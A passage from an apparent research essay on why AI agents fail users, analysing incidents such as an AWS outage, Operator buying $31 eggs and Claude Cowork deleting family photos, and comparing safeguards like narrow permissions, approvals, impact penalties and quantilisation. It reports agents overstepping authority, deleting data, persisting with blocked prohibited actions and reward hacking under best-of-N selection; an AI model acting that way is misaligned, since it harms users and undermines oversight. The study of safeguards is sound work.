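OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* gives another explanation from an AWS employee, who said that engineers had let the AI work without intervention and that the results were "entirely foreseeable". If the engineers foresaw the risk and accepted it to save time, they made a deliberate compromise rather than acting on a false belief. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

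### Ordinary requests with several explanations

A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 through the delivery service Instacart. "Find" doesn't usually mean "buy", and $31 isn't cheap for a dozen eggs, so the agent arguably failed at even the literal request, which suggests an execution failure.

The journalist may also have had a false belief about the agent. If he had known that it might spend money without asking, he would probably have told it not to buy anything. A reminder alone might not have been enough, because he could reasonably have thought that this instruction went without saying.

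The Claude Cowork case has even more possible explanations. A user asked the agent to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The user may have thought the agent would only move files, which would be a false belief about the agent. According to the incident's title in the AI Incident Database, the computer was his wife's, so he may not have known what the folder contained, which would be a false belief about the world. Or he may have known about the photographs and not thought to mention them. Wang and colleagues say the agent misread an ordinary request, which would make it an execution failure. A short conversation with the user might rule out most of these explanations.

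In the gym case, an agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then couldn't put them back. Its user may not have told it to avoid harming other members, just as the employer in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example didn't mention the vase. Or the user may have assumed that the system let members change only their own bookings, which would be a false belief about the world. Finding the source would explain the user's mistake, but it wouldn't determine who should compensate the other member, who hadn't asked the agent for anything.

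None of the eight incidents is a clear case of preference change. Wang and colleagues' category of behavioural drift covers agents that move away from what the user currently wants, but in one of their main examples the agent changed while the user's goal stayed the same. In that example, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks with the goal of making a profit. Customers persuaded it to cut prices to zero and give away stock until the business went broke.

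A closer case is Microsoft Copilot, which kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Some owners may have changed their minds about sharing their code. Others may have discovered that they had published passwords by mistake, in which case the source of the failure would be a false belief about the world. Incident databases probably miss most preference changes too, because an outdated instruction often causes only a minor annoyance.

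### The evidence that would tell sources apart

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, proposes a way to investigate such cases. It divides causes into system factors such as training and system prompts, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding and acting. Investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to identify these causes. The table applies these records to the incidents above.

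| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| User prompts, system prompts and project rules | What the OpenClaw user first asked for, and whether Crane's full rules covered storage |
| Timed log of the agent's inputs and actions | Whether the orders to stop reached the OpenClaw agent before the later deletions |
| How the agent obtained access, and what each tool allows | Whether an engineer knowingly gave Kiro the elevated role |
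| Documentation and change logs | What the product told Lemkin about rollback at the time |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working | Whether an agent mentioned a limit before crossing it |

Ezell and colleagues caution that a reasoning trace may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Even so, these records would usually be enough to separate an execution failure from a specification failure, since they show both what the person asked for and what the agent did.

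They do much less to separate the four sources. The framework includes vague and conflicting instructions among its causes, so an investigator can record that a request was unclear, but the framework has no category for why the user wrote it that way. It suggests asking users for information such as which permissions they gave the agent, but not what they thought those permissions allowed. To identify the source, an investigator would also have to ask the writer:

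1. What did you expect the agent to do first, and when did you expect it to check with you?
2. What did you think it could open, change or delete?
3. What did you believe about the files, accounts and systems involved, including any backups?
4. What did you take for granted, and what had you not considered at all?
5. If you had known this one fact, what would you have typed, and what access would you have given?
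6. Do you still want what you asked for? If not, when did that change?

The fifth question should name a single fact, such as the reach of a token, rather than the whole outcome. It is best to ask it soon after the failure, before the writer has read other people's explanations. The records may also disappear, since Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

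The people and companies involved in an incident also have reasons to prefer some explanations of it. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account, and Railway and Amazon both sell the products involved. Documents can change too, and Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that someone deleted a reference to AI's role from an internal Amazon document about a series of outages before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

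What people wrote or did before a failure is therefore better evidence than what they say afterwards. For example, Crane left the token in a file and relied on backups in the same volume, which fits his claim that he didn't know the danger. Developers could collect more of this evidence by having an agent ask the user what they expect it to do before a risky task, and saving the answer with the log.

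### How to test whether people agree

The usability of the four sources as categories depends partly on whether two people with the same evidence would choose the same one. Nobody has tested this, but a test could follow *AgentRx*, in which three annotators labelled the cause of 30 failed agent runs from complete logs, using fixed definitions and a checklist for unclear cases. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.89.

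One of the nine categories, "under-specified user intent", accounted for a third of the 39 failures in a set of retail tasks. People who have the whole log can apparently agree that a request lacked information. But this category doesn't cover why the information was missing. A language model played the customer in these tasks, so there was no person whose beliefs an annotator could have investigated.

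A test of the four sources could use 100 incidents for which investigators have the prompt, the log and the writer's answers. Two coders would first decide whether the instruction was adequate and then apply the counterfactual test. They would need labels for the four sources, execution failures, causes outside the list (such as faulty reasoning and deliberate compromises), and cases with too little evidence. They should practise on other incidents and settle the definitions before coding the 100 independently.

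Kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each assign one main label to each of 100 incidents, and both use the five labels 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 times. The agreement expected by chance would be 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.26. If they agree on 63 incidents, kappa is (0.63 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.5, well below the kappa of 0.74 that Wang and colleagues' coders reached on their hardest mode.

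Because a failure can have several sources, the coders should also answer yes or no for each source. For a rare source, kappa can be low even when the coders nearly always agree. If each coder finds two preference changes among the 100 incidents and they agree on only one, they give the same answer for 98 incidents, but kappa is 0.49. The sample therefore needs extra cases of any source that rarely appears in the public record.

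Researchers could also test what limits agreement by giving three pairs of coders the same incidents with different evidence. The first pair would have only news reports, the second would also have the logs, and the third would have interviews as well. If agreement is low for the first two pairs and high for the third, the categories work but need evidence that people seldom collect. If agreement is low even with interviews, the problem is probably the definitions. The study would take a lot of time, since *AgentRx*'s annotators needed an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run without interviewing anyone.

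Two coders can agree and both be wrong, especially if they share the same hindsight bias. Researchers could check for this by creating failures whose source they already know. They might ask volunteers to pay a simulated rent bill through an agent, falsely telling some that the agent waits until the due date and others that their salary has already arrived. A third group would read early in a long briefing that they always pay by credit card, and the researchers would keep the cases where volunteers forgot to mention it to the agent. Coders would then try to identify each volunteer's group from the log and an interview. Preference change would be the hardest source to create, because the researchers would have to change what volunteers want after the volunteers had instructed the agent.

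## When the source has to be known and when a general safeguard is enough

Finding the source of a specification failure takes logs and interviews, so it matters how much the choice of remedy depends on knowing the source. The table lists the remedies that fit each source and how they fail when the source is different.

| Source | Remedies that fit | How they fail when the source is different |
|---|---|---|
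| False belief about the agent | Explain or preview what the agent will do; retest the objective with each new agent | An explanation doesn't help a user who is wrong about their balance |
| False belief about the world | Check the facts and report any mismatch | A balance check doesn't help a user who forgot to name their card |
| Omitted context | Reminders, standing notes, past records | A reminder doesn't help a user with a false belief, who sees nothing to add |
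| Preference change | Expiry dates, reconfirmation, time to undo | Reconfirmation doesn't help a user with a false belief, who confirms the same mistake |

Previews are less specialised than the rest, because a preview that includes results can reveal several kinds of mistake. Other measures limit the damage even if no one knows what the writer got wrong.

### Narrow permissions

An agent with narrow permissions has only the access its task needs, so it can't exceed that access even if its user was mistaken about something or forgot to mention it. The alternative is to tell the agent where to stop and rely on it to comply.

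Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents comply with their instructions in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's request, what would count as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

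The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped about as often in the runs they completed (19.1%) as in all runs. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures such as a vague request or a convenient shortcut led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings (17.6%).

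These figures include both specification failures and execution failures. Zhang and colleagues don't sort the failures by source, but some of their 14 kinds of pressure suggest a source. A request with unclear limits leaves out context, outdated documentation can give its reader a false belief about the world, and an expired instruction in the agent's memory resembles a preference change. But an agent that deletes emails when its user asked only for suggestions has failed to follow an adequate request.

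The researchers left the forbidden actions possible because they wanted to see what agents would do unprompted. Their study therefore measures compliance with instructions and doesn't compare instructions with enforced limits. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) makes that comparison in simulated customer service. When an agent had an airline's policy only in its prompt, 66.3% of the changes it made broke the policy. When a program checked each change against rules derived from the policy and blocked violations, the figure was 2.6%. For a shop, the figure fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

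Instructions do help. Adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7% in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026). In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removing a statement of what the agent was allowed to do from 76 coding tasks raised the share of runs that went out of scope from 0–3.9% to 15.8–21.1%, depending on the model. The effect was much smaller in a larger, more varied set of tasks.

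A limit can even help an agent succeed by blocking a mistake that would have spoiled the result. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four checks to a simulated airline's booking system. The share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers haven't replicated the second result. Such checks work only when a program can tell from the system's records whether an action breaks a rule, and a blocked agent may still fail to find another way to complete the task.

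Limits also stop legitimate work. In a banking test without attacks, the agent in Yu and colleagues' study completed 70.8% of tasks with the checks and 79.2% without them. With only 16 tasks, the difference could be chance. The checks blocked a genuine bill payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

A limit is also a specification, so it can go wrong in the same ways as an objective. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules, and 37% of the candidate rules for the airline had structural defects. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools the agent needed to authenticate anyone. Whoever wrote the policy presumably assumed that looking up a customer was allowed. Only 5% of the blocks made by one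 of Reddy and colleagues' hand-written checks were correct.

### Undoing, backing up and approving

Reversible actions give people time to find a mistake of any kind. An agent can move files to a trash folder instead of erasing them, and a bank can hold a payment for a day. This also helps users who change their minds afterwards, which no check beforehand can do. The drawbacks are delay and extra storage.

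Undoing works only if someone notices the problem in time. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which an agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files. The user sees the finished task and has no reason to look further. Some effects can't be undone at all. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. In about half of those, the effects were visible outside the workspace. For example, an agent sent invitations to external partners, and deleting the calendar entry doesn't unsend them.

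Backups protect data only if the agent can't reach them, as PocketOS found when it lost its backups along with its database. Backups can also look like clutter. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder that contains an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the file.

If an agent needs approval before consequential steps, a person can stop a mistake before it has any effect. Qu and colleagues found that agents went out of scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three more permissive frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests OpenHands did barely better than other frameworks, so the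 benefit probably depends on the task and on how developers configure the framework.

Letting the agent decide when to ask the user is risky. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may not explain the difference, because agents may have asked more often in runs where it was easier to stay within bounds. In 68.4% of the runs in which an agent both overstepped and consulted the user, it didn't consult the user until after it had overstepped. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were told to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. Developers can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by requiring approval for certain types of action, such as deleting data or sending money.

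People who approve many harmless steps tend to stop reading them. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people assigned to check automated recommendations come to accept them without scrutiny. In some of the 695 incidents, supervision lapsed because the agent had been performing well. Asking for approval only at serious steps is therefore likely to protect users better than asking at every step.

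### Penalising side effects

An impact measure penalises an agent for changing its surroundings. In a version called attainable utility preservation, the designer chooses several auxiliary goals, and the agent loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a formula that, with one natural choice of scale, is

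adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

R is the stated reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after that action, a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for carrying a box straight through a vase and 8 for going around it. Its auxiliary goals are to display the vase and to reach the window, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the value of displaying it to 0, a penalty of 10/20 = 0.5. Going around takes a little longer and reduces the value of reaching the window to 9, a penalty of 1/20 = 0.05.

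| λ | Through the vase | Round the vase | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 7.95 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 200 | −90 | −2 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase when λ is 1, goes around it when λ is 10, and doesn't move when λ is 200. The original method has no principled way to choose λ. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), existing impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, because agents in open-ended settings can't observe everything they might change.

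Overman and Bayati replace the Q values with scores from small language models, and their algorithm raises λ after a violation and lowers it otherwise. They tested this in a text adventure where a player can gain by lying or stealing. Without the penalty, the agent had an avoidable violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. A mild setting cut the rate to 12.7% with about the same reward, while the strictest setting cut it to 6.2% but lowered the reward to 39.5. Someone has to report each violation for λ to adjust, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The method also needs a safe baseline, and doing nothing isn't always safe, as with the toy train that stops without a new battery.

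### Settling for a good enough action

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits how hard an agent pursues the stated objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser ranks a collection of ordinary behaviour, usually people's, by the stated reward, then chooses at random from the top fraction, q. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that it takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the people it learned from. Suppose q is 0.1 and one trader in 1,000 uses a strategy that would crash the market. The quantiliser will use that strategy at most 1 time in 100, whereas an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action might use it every time. If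 people's behaviour has an average hidden cost of £1 that the reward leaves out, the quantiliser's average hidden cost is at most £10. This guarantee fails if the reward also leaves out benefits, since large benefits from some actions could hide large costs from others in the average.

Quantilisers depend on a source of acceptable behaviour, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. Carey tested quantilisers in three games with faulty rewards. In all three, they did better than agents that maximised the reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation of people in only one.

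Recent research confirms that picking the highest-scoring option is risky. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that the more candidate actions a system chose from, the more it favoured actions with overestimated scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward rose at first and then collapsed as language models chose from more candidate answers. The paper gives a way to calculate where to stop, but it requires true rewards for a sample of answers, which a writer with only a proxy may not have.

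Weaker optimisation also makes an agent worse at everything it was doing properly. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as unlikely to be worth the lost performance as a safeguard. Weaker optimisation also doesn't help an agent follow an individual's preferences. A quantiliser that learned from all of a bank's customers would sometimes pay the rent by card and sometimes from the current account, regardless of which this customer wanted.

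### Choosing a measure for one request

The following example shows how the choice of measure depends on the likely source and the stakes. All its numbers are invented. A bank's agent receives many requests to pay rent, and in 20% of them the customer has made a mistake or no longer wants what they asked for. A wrong payment costs £50 in fees and trouble. The agent can pay at once or take one precaution first:

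- a plain question, such as "Shall I pay the rent today?"
- a fact check, which looks up the balance and warns the customer if it is too low
- a preview with the date, the account and the resulting balance
- a recallable payment, which the customer can cancel for a few days

| | Pay at once | Plain question | Fact check | Preview | Recallable payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per request | £0 | £1 | £0.10 | £2 | £1 |
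| Catches a false belief about the agent (8% of requests) | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Catches a false belief about the world (6%) | 0% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Catches omitted context (4%) | 0% | 20% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Catches a preference change (2%) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| **Average total cost** | **£10.00** | **£6.60** | **£7.40** | **£4.10** | **£5.70** |

The total cost is the cost of the precaution plus £50 times the chance that a problem gets through. The preview lets a problem through in 0.8% + 0.6% + 1.2% + 1.6% = 4.2% of requests, so its total cost is £2 + £2.10 = £4.10. The preview is the best single precaution when the bank doesn't know the source.

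Each of the other precautions is best for one source. If all the mistakes were false beliefs about the agent, the plain question would be best, at £2.00 compared with £3.00 for the preview. If they were all false beliefs about the world, the fact check would be best, at £1.10. The recallable payment would be best for preference change, at £3.00, and the preview would still be best for omitted context, at £5.00. A bank that knew in advance which problem each customer was prone to would pay an average of £2.43 a request, so knowing the source is worth at most £1.67 a request.

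The best safeguard also depends on how much a mistake costs. If a wrong payment cost only £10, the fact check would be best, with an average cost of £1.56 compared with £2.42 for the preview. Now suppose a customer asks to give up a savings account that the bank no longer offers, and a mistake costs £5,000. The mistake can't be undone, so recall is not an option, and even the preview leaves an average cost of £212. The bank could instead stop the agent from closing such accounts and have an employee review the request with the customer. If this costs £30 and catches 90% of problems from every source, the average cost is £130. With these numbers, limiting the agent becomes the better choice once an irreversible mistake costs more than about £1,270.

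Developers shouldn't leave this calculation to the agent. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that language models kept answering questions when, given their stated confidence and the high penalty for errors, they should often have declined.

### Whether containment is enough

A sceptic could argue that diagnosis is unnecessary. If the agent has little access, its actions are reversible and customers see a preview, most mistakes do little damage. Knowing the source saves at most £1.67 a request in the example, less than the cost of phoning the customer to ask what they had believed. The investigator might also get the source wrong, while a backup works whatever the source is.

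But containment leaves the wrong objective in place, where it can cause another failure. In one type of scenario in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited actions in 82% of 100 runs even though the environment blocked them. Those attempts broke a rule and may not have come from a badly stated objective, but a faulty objective would give an agent at least as much reason to keep trying. Containment can also hide a failure, as when a ban on overdrafts conceals that the agent is paying the rent from the wrong account.

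The sceptic's calculation also covers only one request at a time, whereas a diagnosis can improve every later one. Suppose the bank interviews some customers and learns that the most common mistake is to expect payment on the due date. It then makes the agent schedule payments for that date, which removes the false beliefs about the agent. If the change doesn't surprise anyone else, mistakes fall from 20% of requests to 12%. The cheap fact check then becomes the best precaution, at £3.40 a request instead of £4.10 for the preview. With 1,000 requests a month, the bank saves £700 a month, so interviews and changes costing £5,000 pay for themselves in just over seven months.

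The sceptic is therefore right that a general safeguard is enough for a one-off request with limited, reversible consequences. The case for diagnosis is strongest when many people will use the same objective, or when a general safeguard keeps stopping the same kind of action. Safeguards can also make diagnosis easier. When a customer corrects a preview or recalls a payment, the bank can ask what they had expected while they still remember, and before anyone has lost money.
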